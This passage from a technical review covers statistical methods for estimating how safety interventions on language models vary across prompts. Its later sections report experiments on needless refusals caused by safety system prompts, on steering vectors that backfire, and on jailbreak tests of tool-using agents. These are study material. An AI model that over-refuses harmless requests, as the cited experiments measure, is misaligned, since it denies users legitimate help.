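| N3 | Lowers the rate of good outcomes from 50% to 44% for everyone | 0% | 100% | 0 |
| A1 | Raises the rate from 50% to 69% for everyone | 0% | 0% | 0.19 |
| A2 | Helps more as W₁ rises above zero, and less as W₂ does | 25% | 38% | 0.06 |
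| A3 | Helps people with positive W₁ and harms the rest | 0% | 50% | 0.09 |

In N1, the intervention has no effect on anyone, but people's chance of a good outcome still varies widely. It depends on W₁ + W₂ and runs from about 20% to 80% within one standard deviation of the average. A similar safety test would have some prompts that are far more dangerous than others and an intervention that changes none of the answers. N2 is difficult in another way, because the harm grows so slowly from zero that the margin condition holds only with α = 1/2, the hardest case in the earlier table of rates.

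Luedtke and van der Laan compared three estimators. The sequential estimator relearned its subgroup after each tenth of the data. The cross-validated estimator split the data into ten parts and learned each subgroup on nine of them. The oracle estimator used the true benefiting subgroup. No analyst could use the oracle in practice, but it shows how much is lost by having to learn the subgroup. The other two learned the effects with an ensemble of five standard regression methods, and all three used the known probability of assignment.

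In all six populations, every method's lower limit was at or below the true value in about 97.5% or more of simulations. The lower limits from the sequential and cross-validated estimators were generally conservative, as expected.

The two-sided intervals differed more. In the populations without a gain, the sequential interval reached its nominal 95% coverage, while the cross-validated interval covered zero in 90% of datasets or fewer in N1 and N2 at every sample size. In the caption of the coverage plot, the figure for N3 is also about 90%. According to one sentence in the paper, the sequential interval had more than 95% coverage in every population from 500 observations upwards. According to the caption, it did so only in the populations without a gain, which agrees with the paper's later results for the other three.

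A simplified case shows how cross-validation can go wrong when the effect is zero. Suppose there is only one kind of prompt and ten folds, and the estimated effect over the whole dataset happens to be exactly zero. Each fold's estimate then has the opposite sign from the combined estimate of the other nine, which the learner uses to decide whether to switch the intervention on. The learner therefore leaves the intervention off for folds with positive estimates, which score zero, and switches it on for folds with negative estimates, which score below zero. The average score falls about 1.7 standard errors below zero, and it can easily fall more than two below when the overall estimate is slightly negative. The estimator is still unbiased, because datasets with a clearly positive overall estimate offset these low scores, but its distribution is lopsided.

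This failure is less harmful than it looks from the coverage figures. The lower limits were above zero in at most about 2.5% of datasets, so roughly three quarters or more of the cross-validated misses must have been intervals that lay entirely below zero. Raising the upper limits of those intervals to zero fixes them. Luedtke and van der Laan make the same point, and say they report the uncorrected intervals because these show when an estimator is not approximately normal. They also acknowledge that a cross-validated estimator beat their own method in many settings. That estimator lacks a proof for populations where some effects are exactly zero.

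The results are also relevant to their unproved conjecture about the floor under the standard deviations. They tried floors of 0.1, 0.001 and 10⁻²⁰, and the two smallest gave essentially identical results. The floor matters when the learned subgroup is empty, which is usually the case in N3 once the sample is large. The interval still covered zero at least as often as it should. This supports the conjecture for one simple kind of harm, with four covariates and a good learner.

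### The price of learning in sequence

In the populations with a real gain, the sequential interval covered the true value too rarely in small samples. Its coverage rose slowly to nearly 95% at 4,000 observations. The cross-validated interval's coverage was near 95% in large samples in all three populations, including A2, where no theorem guarantees it.

Nearly all the sequential misses came from upper limits that were too low, the error that regret causes. A 95% interval covers the true gain about 92% of the time if regret lowers the estimate by half a standard error, and about 83% if it lowers it by a full one. A developer with fewer than 4,000 prompts should therefore put little trust in the upper limit, even with covariates as simple as these. Using an embedding as the covariates would probably require many more prompts.

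Power is the chance of detecting a gain that exists. Luedtke and van der Laan counted a gain as detected when the lower limit was above zero. Power rose towards 100% for all three estimators as the samples grew. The sequential estimator had slightly less power than the cross-validated one, but the difference between them was typically smaller than the difference between either one and the oracle.

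The sequential estimator loses power because the first tenth of the data supplies no scores and the early subgroups are learned from little data. It learns its nine subgroups from 10%, 20% and so on up to 90% of the observations, an average of half, while the cross-validated estimator learns each subgroup from 90%. Suppose a method that scored every observation would detect a given gain in 80% of datasets. Losing a tenth of the scores reduces that rate to about 76%. If the poorer subgroups also capture a tenth less of the gain, the rate falls to about 67%. Luedtke and van der Laan think the loss in their simulations is acceptable in exchange for an estimator with a proof.

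### An effect in one group out of four

Luedtke and van der Laan's paper on the optimal value includes a simulated population much like the running example. It has four equally common groups, each with a 40% rate of good outcomes without the intervention. The intervention raises the rate to 60% in one group and does nothing in the other three, so the optimal value is 0.45 and the targeting gain is 0.05. The chance of getting the intervention is 50% in the group that benefits and rises to 80% across the others.

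They drew 2,000 datasets of 1,000 observations and another 2,000 of 4,000 observations, and compared the sequential estimator with an ordinary one-step estimator that learns and scores on the same data. They also ran three other designs. In one, a single continuous covariate determines the effect, which is zero for about 42% of people, and the gain is only 0.008. Another has a continuous covariate but almost no effects of exactly zero. The last has two stages of treatment, and the second stage has no effect.

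The sequential interval for the optimal value had close to 95% coverage in all four designs. The ordinary interval came close only in the design without exact zeros, and even there its lower limit exceeded the true value too often. In every design, the ordinary estimator was too high on average and the sequential estimator was too low, but the sequential estimator had a smaller bias and its intervals were only slightly longer.

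Luedtke and van der Laan also tested the m-out-of-n bootstrap on 500 simulated datasets per design, each with 1,000 observations, using every m from 100 to 1,000 in steps of 100. The ordinary bootstrap, where m equals n, covered the true value in 77% of datasets in the four-group population and in 65% with the continuous covariate and many zero effects. Smaller values of m brought coverage close to 95%, but the intervals were 1.5 to 2 times as long as the sequential ones. If interval length shrank in proportion to 1/√n, a developer would need 2.25 to 4 times as many prompts to match the length of the sequential intervals.

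The comparison favours the bootstrap in one respect, because they picked the best m knowing the true answer. They acknowledge that choosing m separately for each dataset could do better, but doubt that it would close the gap. In the design without exact zeros, both methods performed well, and the sequential intervals were slightly shorter.

Luedtke and van der Laan also tested how much the order of the observations matters. In the continuous design with many zero effects, they computed the sequential interval twice for each dataset, with the observations in different orders. The two intervals either both covered the truth or both missed it in 94% of datasets with 250 or 1,000 observations, and in 93% with 4,000. If each interval misses about 5% of the time and the two differ in 6% of datasets, more than half of the intervals that missed the truth would have covered it in the other order.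 The size of the first chunk mattered much less. With 1,000 observations, increasing it from 25 to 100 changed coverage by less than one percentage point and made the intervals about 4% longer.

These designs were easier than a real test. In the single-stage continuous designs, the authors supplied the true mean outcomes when scoring, so the estimator had to learn only the rule. None of the four designs includes the case where there is no effect at all.

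### A population with infinitely many best rules

In their paper on adaptive experiments, Whitehouse and colleagues simulated people with five covariates, each uniform between 0 and 1. The intervention raised the outcome by 1 when the first covariate was below 0.4, changed nothing between 0.4 and 0.7, and lowered the outcome by 1 above 0.7. A rule that applies the intervention when the first covariate is below a cutoff is best for any cutoff from 0.4 to 0.7, so infinitely many rules are best. The allowed rules were decision trees with at most two levels of splits.

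The target was 0.35, the gain over applying the intervention to a random half of people. The gain over applying it to nobody is 0.40. With a random baseline, the scores vary whatever rule the learner picks, so the design does not test what happens when their variance shrinks to zero.

They compared their version of the sequential estimator with methods that learn a rule on half of the data and score it on the other half. They also varied how the experiment assigned the intervention. In the simplest version, a fair coin decided every case. In the others, assignment increasingly favoured whichever condition had done better so far, and the chance of getting the other condition after t observations fell in proportion to t^(−γ). The table gives the coverage of their estimator and the better of the half-split methods over 250 datasets, for the two extremes of assignment.

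| Observations | Sequential, fair coin | Half split, fair coin | Sequential, γ = 1/2 | Half split, γ = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 88.0% | 88.8% | 77.2% | 85.6% |
| 5,000 | 95.2% | 94.0% | 82.0% | 90.8% |
| 10,000 | 96.0% | 96.4% | 81.6% | 89.2% |
| 15,000 | 93.2% | 94.0% | 80.4% | 88.4% |

With a fair coin, both methods fall short with 2,000 observations and do well with 5,000 or more. The shortfall is notable because the effects are five times the standard deviation of the outcome's random noise. But the scores did not use predicted outcomes, so they varied with the whole outcome, which averages about 1. The interval formula gives a sequential margin of about 0.06 with 2,000 observations and 0.02 with 15,000.

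Whitehouse and colleagues report that the sequential intervals were the narrowest among the methods with good coverage. With 15,000 observations, the sequential method used 13,000 for scoring and the half-split methods used 7,500. That difference alone would make the half-split intervals about 1.3 times as wide. Intervals from learning and scoring on all the data contained the true value in only 51% to 66% of datasets, and coverage did not improve with more data.

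In the columns for γ = 1/2, coverage does not improve between 5,000 and 15,000 observations, even though the theorem for the sequential estimator implies that it must eventually approach 95%. A pointwise guarantee may therefore tell us little about coverage in a test of realistic size. After 10,000 observations, only about one person in 200 gets the less favoured condition, and the authors found that regret shrinks slowly relative to the standard error. The half-split method in the table did better partly because its intervals were about 1.5 times as wide. Another half-split method covered the truth in only 48% to 57% of datasets. A developer who can choose how to assign the intervention has good reason to keep assigning it at random with probability 1/2.

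### How much smoothing costs

In the simulation in Whitehouse and colleagues' smoothing paper, the effect is zero for 20% of people and ranges continuously down to zero for the rest. They drew 250 datasets of 5,000 observations for each of three values of the margin exponent α (0.75, 1 and 1.25). The analyst has to assume a value of α to choose the smoothing parameter β, and the paper's formula gives a β of about 27 for α = 1.

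When the assumed α was within 0.1 of the truth, coverage lay between 91.6% and 93.2%. With only 250 datasets, most of these figures are compatible with a true coverage of 95%, but the two lowest, both from the version with α = 1.25, are not. Coverage fell further when the assumed α was much too large, which leads to a small β and too much smoothing. The authors therefore recommend choosing a larger β when in doubt, although this requires more accurate predictions of the outcomes.

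They do not report the widths of their intervals, so their simulation cannot show whether smoothing loses precision, as Li and Brunskill argue. They also do not simulate the case where the intervention has no effect at all. Li and Brunskill do, but for the gain over the best single intervention. Of these simulations, only N1 therefore gives evidence on how an interval for the targeting gain behaves in that case.

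### Correlated prompts

The people are independent in all of these simulations, and each observation is an independent draw except where assignment is adaptive. The designs described in detail also have only a handful of numerical covariates. Red-team prompts are text, and many may be variants of a single template, so a model that resists one tends to resist the others. The coverage figures and sample sizes do not carry over to such data.

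A developer could build a no-effect test from real prompts by running the baseline model on each one and tossing a coin to label each response as baseline or intervention. The true gain is then zero for every kind of prompt. The developer can repeat the coin tosses thousands of times without generating new responses, and count how often the lower limit rises above zero. This would reveal a learner that overfits the embedding, or a sample too small for the normal approximation.

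A simulation in which the label makes no difference to the response would not show the problem with correlated prompts, because independent coin tosses leave the errors in the scores uncorrelated even if every variant of a template gets the same answer. The problem appears when the intervention works on some templates and fails on others. Then 2,000 prompts from 50 templates may carry little more information about the gain than 50 independent prompts would.

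To simulate this, the developer would have to add effects that differ between templates, for example by changing some unsafe labels to safe, and then draw whole templates at random instead of single prompts. The developer would still know the true gain, but the coverage would depend on how much the added effects vary between templates. A realistic figure for that variation has to come from experiments on real interventions.

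## Reanalyses of randomised trials in people

Trials in people contain effects that nobody designed, but the true gain is unknown, so a reanalysis cannot measure coverage. It can show how much the answer depends on choices that should not matter, such as which people are randomly placed in the half of the data used for learning. Li and Brunskill found that changing this random split alone could change the conclusion on three of the four datasets they analysed.

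### Four datasets

Li and Brunskill applied their K-fold test, which estimates the gain over giving everyone the best single intervention. They compared it with a single random half-and-half split, which they repeated 100 times with different halves.

| Dataset | People | Options | Estimated gain | 95% interval | Splits that find a gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job Corps, altered | 10,214 | 2 | $10.10 a week | $4.67 to $15.53 | 89% |
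| Depression | 647 | 3 | Not significant | Includes zero | 8% |
| Online courses | 199,517 | 6 | 0.18 points | −0.33 to 0.69 | 5% |
| Jokes | 48,447 | 10 | 0.134 out of 5 | 0.094 to 0.174 | 100% |

Li and Brunskill report 0.18% ± 0.26% for the courses and 0.134 ± 0.0206 for the jokes. They call these confidence intervals, but the figure after each ± must be one standard error, because dividing the estimate by it gives their z-statistic (the estimate divided by its standard error). The 95% intervals in the table are therefore about twice as wide as theirs.

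Job Corps is a US training programme for young people on low incomes. To build in a benefit from targeting, Li and Brunskill altered the records of participants aged 18 and 19. Their replication package (2026) adds $30 to weekly earnings in the control group, subtracts $5 in the training group, and raises any negative earnings to zero. The targeting rule could use only three age groups. The alteration guarantees that some benefit exists, but its true size is unknown because it also depends on the real effects in the other groups. It also left training for everyone and training for no one nearly tied, and whichever of the two won more often did so in only 58% of the splits. The test detected the benefit, but its proof assumes a clear winner and so offers little assurance here.

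The depression trial compared the drug nefazodone, a form of psychotherapy, and the two together over 12 weeks. Li and Brunskill used 50 covariates and found no significant benefit from choosing the treatment patient by patient (p = 0.42). Earlier analysts had reached similar conclusions, and one group had learned a rule that gave everyone the combination. But all of these analyses used the same trial, so if a real benefit happened not to show up in its data, every method would tend to miss it. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement across separate trials would be.

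In the online courses, researchers tested short exercises on making study plans or on why the course mattered to the learner. Only about 10% of learners complete such courses, and the interval suggests that personalising the exercise would add at most 0.7 percentage points to that rate. The interval treats learners as independent, although they came from 247 courses. If effects differ between courses, an interval for the gain in new courses should be wider.

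The replication package describes two of the six covariates in the course data as hours of engagement and progress through the course. Nobody could know these before assigning an exercise. The exercise might also change them, which would bias the estimated effects. However, Li and Brunskill inferred these definitions from the original study, and the variables may instead be answers to an enrolment survey.

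The joke data come from a recommendation website rather than a trial. Li and Brunskill took users who had rated ten popular jokes, randomly assigned each user one of the ten, and hid the other nine ratings. They used each user's ratings of other jokes as covariates. Every method found a gain in every split of the full data, but in smaller subsets the K-fold test found a significant gain only with 25,000 users or more. If having fewer users had only reduced precision, about 4,400 would have given an even chance of a significant result. More were probably needed because rules learned from fewer users were worse.

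### How a split decides the answer

The single split found a significant benefit in 8% of random partitions of the depression data and 5% of those of the course data. A rival method by Kosuke Imai and Michael Lingzhi Li, which rotates folds within one random partition, found one in 11% of partitions of the course data. On Job Corps, where a benefit certainly exists, the single split failed to detect it in 11% of partitions. Some partitions of the course data gave 95% intervals that did not overlap.

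Part of this variation comes from the people who supply the scores. Suppose every split led to the same rule, and let z be the z-statistic for that rule's gain on the full data. The estimate from a random half varies around the full estimate with a spread of one full-data standard error, and the half's own standard error is √2 times as large. The half's z-statistic is therefore about

(z + N)/√2,

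where N is standard normal noise that comes only from the split. The result is significant if this exceeds 1.96, which happens when N is above 2.77 − z. If z is 1, about 4% of splits declare a gain. The share is 22% for a z of 2, 59% for 3 and 89% for 4. Even a dataset with strong evidence of a gain can therefore yield many splits that miss it.

The learned rule also changes from split to split. On the depression data, only 2% of patients got the same recommendation from every rule learned in the K-fold test. The K-fold estimate there was about 0.2 standard errors above zero. With that estimate and a fixed rule, a benefit would be declared in about 0.5% of splits, so changes in the rule probably explain most of the 8%.

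An analyst who is free to choose the split can get either answer. On the depression data, an analyst who tries 20 random splits has an 81% chance of finding at least one with a significant benefit. On the Job Corps data, 20 splits give a 90% chance that at least one fails to detect the benefit. This can happen without any intent to mislead, for example when an analyst reruns the code with a new random seed after a disappointing result.

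These shares are not false positive rates, because nobody knows whether the true benefit is zero. Stanford's *Statistical test helps judge the value of personalization* (2026) reports that traditional methods "falsely declared" a benefit 7% of the time in the depression example, and in the same article Li warns that health workers might waste effort tailoring care for no benefit. In their paper, Li and Brunskill write only "likely falsely".

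When the benefit is zero, a valid test on a single split with a threshold of 1.96 has a false positive rate of about 2.5%. That rate is an average over many datasets, so far more than 2.5% of splits may be significant on one dataset and almost none on another. It applies to an analyst who picks one split without looking at the results. If the analyst reports the best of 20 splits, the rate is between 2.5% and 40%, depending on how closely the results of different splits agree.

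### Fixing the split or averaging over many

One remedy is pre-registration, where the analyst publishes the plan before seeing any outcomes. The plan has to specify the random seed as well as the method, so that the analyst can't choose the split. The result still depends on which split the seed happens to produce. A pre-registered single split of the Job Corps data would still have had an 11% chance of missing the benefit.

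Averaging over many splits, as the K-fold test does, reduces that luck, but it cannot remove the luck in who joined the trial. Li and Brunskill used 100 random splits, and the estimate settled after about 75 on Job Corps and about five on the jokes. Their variance formula includes a term for variation between splits, but as written it divides that term by the sample size, which makes it negligible. This probably does little harm with 100 splits, since averaging removes most of the noise the term is meant to represent.

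An analyst can also compute a p-value for each split and combine them, but the result can depend heavily on the formula. Li and Brunskill applied two formulas to the 100 p-values that Imai and Li's method produced on the depression data. The Cauchy combination test gave 0.004, while a method based on quantiles gave 1. The Cauchy test converts each p-value p into tan(π(0.5 − p)), which is very large when p is close to 0 and very negative when p is close to 1, so one extreme split can determine the result. On Job Corps, one split with a p-value near 1 made the single-split method's combined p-value 1, although the method had found the benefit on most splits. The quantile method, which in its simplest form doubles the median p-value, is much less sensitive to a few extreme splits. Neither formula gives an interval for the size of the gain.

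The choice of learner can also change whether the benefit is significant after averaging. In the main analysis of the depression data, Li and Brunskill learned rules as single decision trees and found no significant benefit. When they used forests of many trees instead, the benefit was significant in the K-fold test. Both estimates were small, at 0.1 and 0.5 points on the depression scale, but a reader who saw only whether each was significant would think the analyses contradicted each other. A pre-registered plan therefore also needs to specify the learner, the covariates and the way of combining splits.

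### Job assistance in Jordan

Whitehouse and colleagues applied their sequential estimator to an experiment that Caria, Gordon and colleagues (2024) report in *An adaptive targeted field experiment*. The experiment tested ways to help 1,663 Syrian refugees and 2,107 Jordanians find work. Participants received a cash payment of about $92, information about job interviews, help with planning a job search, or a control treatment of a leaflet and a few dollars. As results came in, people were more likely to be assigned treatments that seemed to work for similar people, but every treatment kept at least a 5% chance of being assigned. The reanalysis estimated the gain over giving everyone the control treatment, which is closer to the targeting gain than what the other four reanalyses estimated.

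Caria and colleagues used a Bayesian model, which combines the data with prior assumptions about likely employment rates. They divided people into 16 groups by nationality, sex, education and work history, and chose the treatment with the highest estimated employment rate for each group. The prior rules out exact ties, so every group has a unique best treatment. It also makes large differences likely. When Whitehouse and colleagues simulated draws from the prior, the best treatment in a group typically beat the second best by about 16 percentage points. By contrast, the abstract of an earlier version of *An Adaptive Targeted Field Experiment* describes the immediate average effects as close to zero.

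The table gives both sets of estimates, in percentage points of employment. Whitehouse and colleagues calculated the Bayesian figures for two and four months themselves, using the original method.

| Group | Time | Bayesian estimate | Sequential estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 6 weeks | 1.70 (0.07 to 3.33) | 0.26 (−1.98 to 2.51) |
| Everyone | 2 months | 4.42 (1.97 to 6.91) | 2.09 (−1.53 to 5.71) |
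| Everyone | 4 months | 2.73 (0.59 to 4.93) | −0.07 (−2.65 to 2.50) |
| Syrians | 6 weeks | 1.49 (−0.73 to 3.87) | 0.33 (−2.69 to 3.34) |
| Syrians | 2 months | 8.30 (4.08 to 12.61) | 7.12 (1.25 to 12.99) |
| Syrians | 4 months | 4.97 (1.46 to 8.74) | 3.36 (−0.74 to 7.46) |
| Jordanians | 6 weeks | 1.94 (−0.39 to 4.27) | −0.05 (−2.99 to 2.90) |
| Jordanians | 2 months | 1.83 (−0.92 to 4.72) | −1.76 (−6.14 to 2.62) |
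| Jordanians | 4 months | 1.01 (−2.06 to 4.21) | −2.46 (−5.51 to 0.60) |

Five of the nine Bayesian intervals exclude zero, but only one of the sequential intervals does, the one for Syrians at two months. A simple correction for looking at nine intervals would move its lower limit from 1.25 to about −1.2, so that the interval included zero, although an analyst who had named this group and time in advance would not need the correction. The Bayesian analysis also gives a large gain for Syrians at two months, but both methods used the same people, so unusually good results among them by chance would have raised both estimates.

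The Bayesian estimate is higher in every row, and both methods may contribute to the difference. The Bayesian estimate cannot be negative, because the control treatment is one of the options in every group. It also uses the same data to choose the treatments and to estimate their gain, which Whitehouse and colleagues say is safe only if the assumed model is correct. The sequential method avoids this problem, but it has to learn a good rule from little data. Sixteen groups and four treatments make 64 combinations, averaging only 58 people each, so the early rules were probably poor and lowered the estimates. In Luedtke and van der Laan's simulations, the upper limits of a similar estimator were often too low with fewer than 4,000 observations. The sequential results therefore do not rule out a gain for the whole population.

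### Joke ratings with a known answer

The true answer can be computed from the joke ratings, because many users rated every joke. Whitehouse and colleagues treated 14,116 such users as a complete population and drew samples from it with replacement. They used five jokes as treatments, added random noise to the ratings, and included an exact duplicate of the most popular joke. Choosing between the two copies makes no difference to the average rating, so the best rule is not unique.

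With random assignment at equal probabilities, the sequential intervals covered the true gain in 95% to 97% of 250 simulated datasets at every sample size from 2,000 to 20,000. The better of the half-split methods had 91% to 96% coverage. When the analyst learned and scored a rule on the same data, coverage was about 2% to 10%, far lower than in the fully simulated population. Whitehouse and colleagues suggest that the duplicate joke created many equally promising rules for this method to overfit.

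The preferences in this test are real, but Whitehouse and colleagues chose the noise and the tie. The true gain is also approximate, because they searched for the best rule with a fast method that is not guaranteed to find it. A developer could build a similar test for a safety intervention by recording many responses to each prompt with and without the intervention, and treating the observed rates of safe responses as the true rates.

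## Experiments on how safety interventions vary across prompts

The methods in the earlier sections differ mainly in how they handle effects that are zero, close to zero or negative, so it matters how common such effects are. In controlled experiments on language models, the gains vary widely between kinds of prompt, and for many kinds there is no detectable effect. Clear harm is rarer when the outcome measures only safety, but it is easy to find when the outcome also counts needless refusals.

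### Clusters without a detectable change

Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, compared models before and after an alteration. They grouped prompts by meaning, or used a prompt collection's existing categories, and ran both models on the same prompts. For each group, a language model read about 20 pairs of answers and described how the two models differed. A second language model then scored answers to held-back prompts by how well they fitted the description, with no label showing which model produced them. If the scores separated the two models, the difference counted as validated. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction for multiple tests kept the expected share of false findings to at most 5%.

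The table shows the number of clusters with a validated difference, averaged over three runs. The Persona prompts are about personality and values, the BOLD prompts are openings that may elicit stereotypes, and the TruthfulQA prompts invite common misconceptions.

| Alteration | Persona (135 clusters) | BOLD (50) | TruthfulQA (15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on another model's reasoning | 108 | 25.3 | 12.7 |
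| Editing ten facts | 41 | 37.3 | 12.7 |
| Unlearning Harry Potter | 0 | 10.0 | 0.7 |

Of the three, unlearning is closest to a safety intervention, since developers also use it to remove dangerous knowledge. Its row looks like an exceptional law, with a change detected in a fifth of the BOLD clusters and none of the Persona clusters. However, the effect in the other clusters may not be exactly zero, because the test may have missed differences smaller than the weakest ones it detected for unlearning, which had an AUC of about 0.57. The AUC is the chance that the scores rank a random pair of answers, one from each model, in the right order, and guessing gives 0.5.

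The test also looks for any difference in the text, whether or not it makes the model safer. Whether an effect is zero depends on the outcome measured. For example, editing facts in the model barely changed its probabilities of "Yes" and "No" on the Persona questions, but its free-form answers differed detectably in 41 clusters.

Validation used fresh prompts, so selection alone cannot explain the counts, apart from the permitted share of false findings. The reported sizes are less reliable. For unlearning on BOLD, the average AUC was 0.588 among the clusters that passed, but the same held-back answers were used both to select those clusters and to measure their AUC. On prompts from other clusters, the same descriptions averaged 0.551. Part of that drop may be real, because a difference can be weaker in other clusters.

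### A clinical prompt that helps when information is missing

*Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (Afrasyab, 2026) tested an intervention whose benefit should depend on the question. The intervention is a prompt, or "wrapper", that tells a model to list the evidence it has and lacks, and not to give a firm diagnosis or treatment if the evidence is insufficient. Four models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, each answered 300 medical questions twice, once with the wrapper and once with a standard prompt, which gave 1,200 pairs of answers. A judge model labelled an answer unsafe if it was overconfident given the evidence.

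The wrapper reduced the unsafe rate from 49.3% to 24.7%. The reduction varied with the kind of question:

| Kind of question | Pairs | Unsafe, standard | Unsafe, wrapper | Reduction in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical context removed | 572 | 46.5% | 14.9% | 31.6 (27.4 to 35.7) |
| Test results missing | 176 | 54.5% | 26.7% | 27.8 (19.9 to 36.4) |
| Uncertain context | 204 | 34.3% | 15.2% | 19.1 (13.2 to 25.5) |
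| Reworded | 84 | 65.5% | 46.4% | 19.0 (6.0 to 32.1) |
| Full information | 164 | 64.0% | 57.3% | 6.7 (−1.8 to 15.2) |

Afrasyab ran 13 tests, one on the whole set and the others on subsets by model, dataset and kind of question, and corrected them for multiple comparisons. All the results were significant except the one for full information (p = 0.16). The interval for that result includes both no effect and a gain of 15 points.

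In 348 pairs the wrapper's answer was safe and the standard answer unsafe, and in 52 pairs the reverse was true. Those 52 pairs do not show that the wrapper made answers to any question less safe, because chance can also produce such pairs. If an intervention does nothing and 80% of answers are safe in each condition, chance will make 16% of pairs look like improvements and 16% look like harm. When Afrasyab generated five answers to the same question under the same conditions, all five got the same label only 68% of the time.

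All five estimated effects are positive, so the estimated benefiting subgroup is the whole set and the estimated targeting gain equals the average effect, 24.7 points. A developer who cared only about safety would have no reason to limit this intervention to certain prompts.

One reason is accuracy. On 330 pairs with full information, the share of correct diagnoses fell from 80.3% to 50.3%, mostly because models declined to give a diagnosis. The drop was 2 points for GPT-5.5, 7 for Claude Opus 4.8, 10 for Grok 4.3 and 58 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. The overall drop of 30 points is much larger than the simple average of these four (19), so Gemini must account for at least 40% of the pairs. The loss of accuracy from the wrapper therefore depends heavily on which model a developer uses.

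### Putting a price on needless refusals

A developer can put safety and its cost into one outcome. Let S be 1 if the response is safe and 0 if not, and let R be 1 if the model needlessly refuses a question it should have answered. The net outcome is

Y = S − λR,

where λ is the harm of one needless refusal relative to one unsafe answer. The conditional effect is then the rise in the safe rate minus λ times the rise in the rate of needless refusals. The outcome is still bounded, as the theorems require.

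For the clinical questions with full information, a lost correct diagnosis can stand in for a needless refusal. The net effect on these questions is then 6.7 − 30λ points, which is negative if λ is above 0.22, so the same answers can show a benefit or a harm depending on a value judgement about λ. With λ = 1, and assuming no such loss on the other four kinds of question, using the wrapper everywhere gains 20.6 points and using it only on those four kinds gains 23.7, so targeting now adds about 3 points.

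System prompts that discourage unsafe answers often have this kind of cost. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, ran 13 models with 72 system prompts. Ten open-weight models received 600 unsafe and 250 safe requests under each prompt, while three proprietary models received only 28 to 30 requests. The analysis borrows two quantities from signal detection theory. Discriminability, d′, measures how well a model's refusals separate unsafe requests from safe ones, and the criterion, c, measures its reluctance to refuse anything. They determine the two refusal rates:

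refusals of unsafe requests = Φ(d′/2 − c)

refusals of safe requests = Φ(−d′/2 − c),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

Gupta and Tanwisuth found that system prompts mainly changed c. It averaged 0.553 under prompts that put answering first and 0.302 under prompts that put refusing first, and it was lower under the latter for all 13 models. Differences in d′ were smaller and less consistent. If d′ stays at 2.4, a typical value in the experiment, this change in c raises refusals of unsafe requests from 74% to 82% and refusals of safe requests from 4% to 7%.

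Now suppose that a kind of request is harmful with probability h, and that every refusal of a harmful request prevents an unsafe answer. Before rounding, the two rises are 7.4 and 2.7 points, so the net effect of switching from the answering prompt to the refusing one is

7.4h − 2.7λ(1 − h) points.

The effect is positive only for kinds of request that are harmful more than 27% of the time when λ = 1, or more than 65% of the time when λ = 5. Since most user requests are harmless, a prompt that clearly helps on a red-team set can lower the mean net outcome in ordinary use, even though its targeting gain is positive.

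If the outcome measures only safety, the intervention has exactly zero effect on harmless requests, and the outcome does not vary, because a refusal and a helpful answer both count as safe. Luedtke and van der Laan's theorem on the optimal value exempts this case. If the outcome also penalizes needless refusals, the effects are no longer exactly zero, but many may be small and negative, which would make the margin condition harder to satisfy.

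Other experiments also find that safety interventions increase refusals of harmless prompts. *Please refuse to answer me!* (2026) reports that system prompts emphasising safety increased refusals on three sets of harmless prompts. In *Enmo Safety* (2026), refusals of harmless tasks for AI agents rose from 42.3% without the safeguard to 61.5% with its latest version. Those percentages match 11 and 16 refusals out of 26, so the test may have been very small. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that stronger steering increases refusals of both harmful and harmless prompts.

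*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) compared two OpenAI models that differed only in their safety training. One learned when to refuse, and the other learned to be as helpful as the safety rules allow, which the paper calls safe-completion training. Each model answered about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users four times each, and a classifier sorted the prompts by apparent intent. Compared with refusal training, safe-completion training improved safety on dual-use prompts, which could serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose, and left it about the same on benign and malicious ones.

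Yuan and colleagues also measured helpfulness, but only among the answers that the judge labelled safe. Comparing the models on this measure does not estimate a conditional effect, because the training changes which answers are safe. If one model gives safe but unhelpful answers to hard prompts where the other gives unsafe ones, its average helpfulness can be lower even though it does better on those prompts.

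Their training reward, which multiplies a helpfulness score by a safety score, avoids this problem because every answer counts. But if a developer used it as the outcome, a completely unhelpful refusal would score zero, the same as a dangerous answer. A developer should choose λ or the scoring formula before seeing the results, because trying several and reporting the best is another form of selection.

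### Steering that backfires on single prompts

Steering experiments give clearer evidence that an intervention can have the opposite of its intended effect on some prompts. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that a developer adds to a model's internal activations to encourage some behaviour. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) learned vectors for 40 datasets of multiple-choice questions and tested them on held-out questions. In several datasets, steering moved the model away from the desired answer on almost half of the questions.

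*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 such datasets on the chat version of Llama 2 7B, using 250 questions to learn each vector and 500 to test it. Steering had the opposite of the intended effect on about a third of the test questions, and the share ranged from 3% to 50% between datasets. All seven ways of constructing the vectors had a positive effect on average.

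Sampling noise cannot explain these reversals, because both teams measured the model's relative preference for the two answers from its output scores instead of sampling one answer. Braun and colleagues also found that vectors learned from different samples of 200 to 500 questions were nearly identical, so the choice of training questions explains little. But a small change in preference may not change which answer the model chooses, so many of the effects, positive and negative, would be zero if the outcome were the chosen answer.

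The reversals also do not establish that b(W) is negative for a recognisable kind of prompt. A developer who drops every question that moved the wrong way is choosing the subgroup by its results, and cannot apply that rule to a new question. The covariates have to predict the reversal in advance. Tan and colleagues found that part of the variation depended on whether the desired answer was labelled A or B, or was "Yes" or "No". These features of the test format may be useless for sorting real requests. A follow-up, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), reports fewer reversals where the training examples' activation differences point in similar directions. This helps developers choose which behaviours to steer, but it does not identify the prompts on which steering a given behaviour will fail.

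### Reversals between domains and languages

*Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested six models as agents with access to tools in six fields, including finance, law and human resources. In every model, extra safety instructions raised the share of jailbreak runs without a forbidden tool call by 15 to 42 percentage points. On legitimate requests, the rate of forbidden calls was 1.8% without the instructions and 1.9% with them. This rate does not measure needless refusals, because a model that called no tools at all would score 0%.

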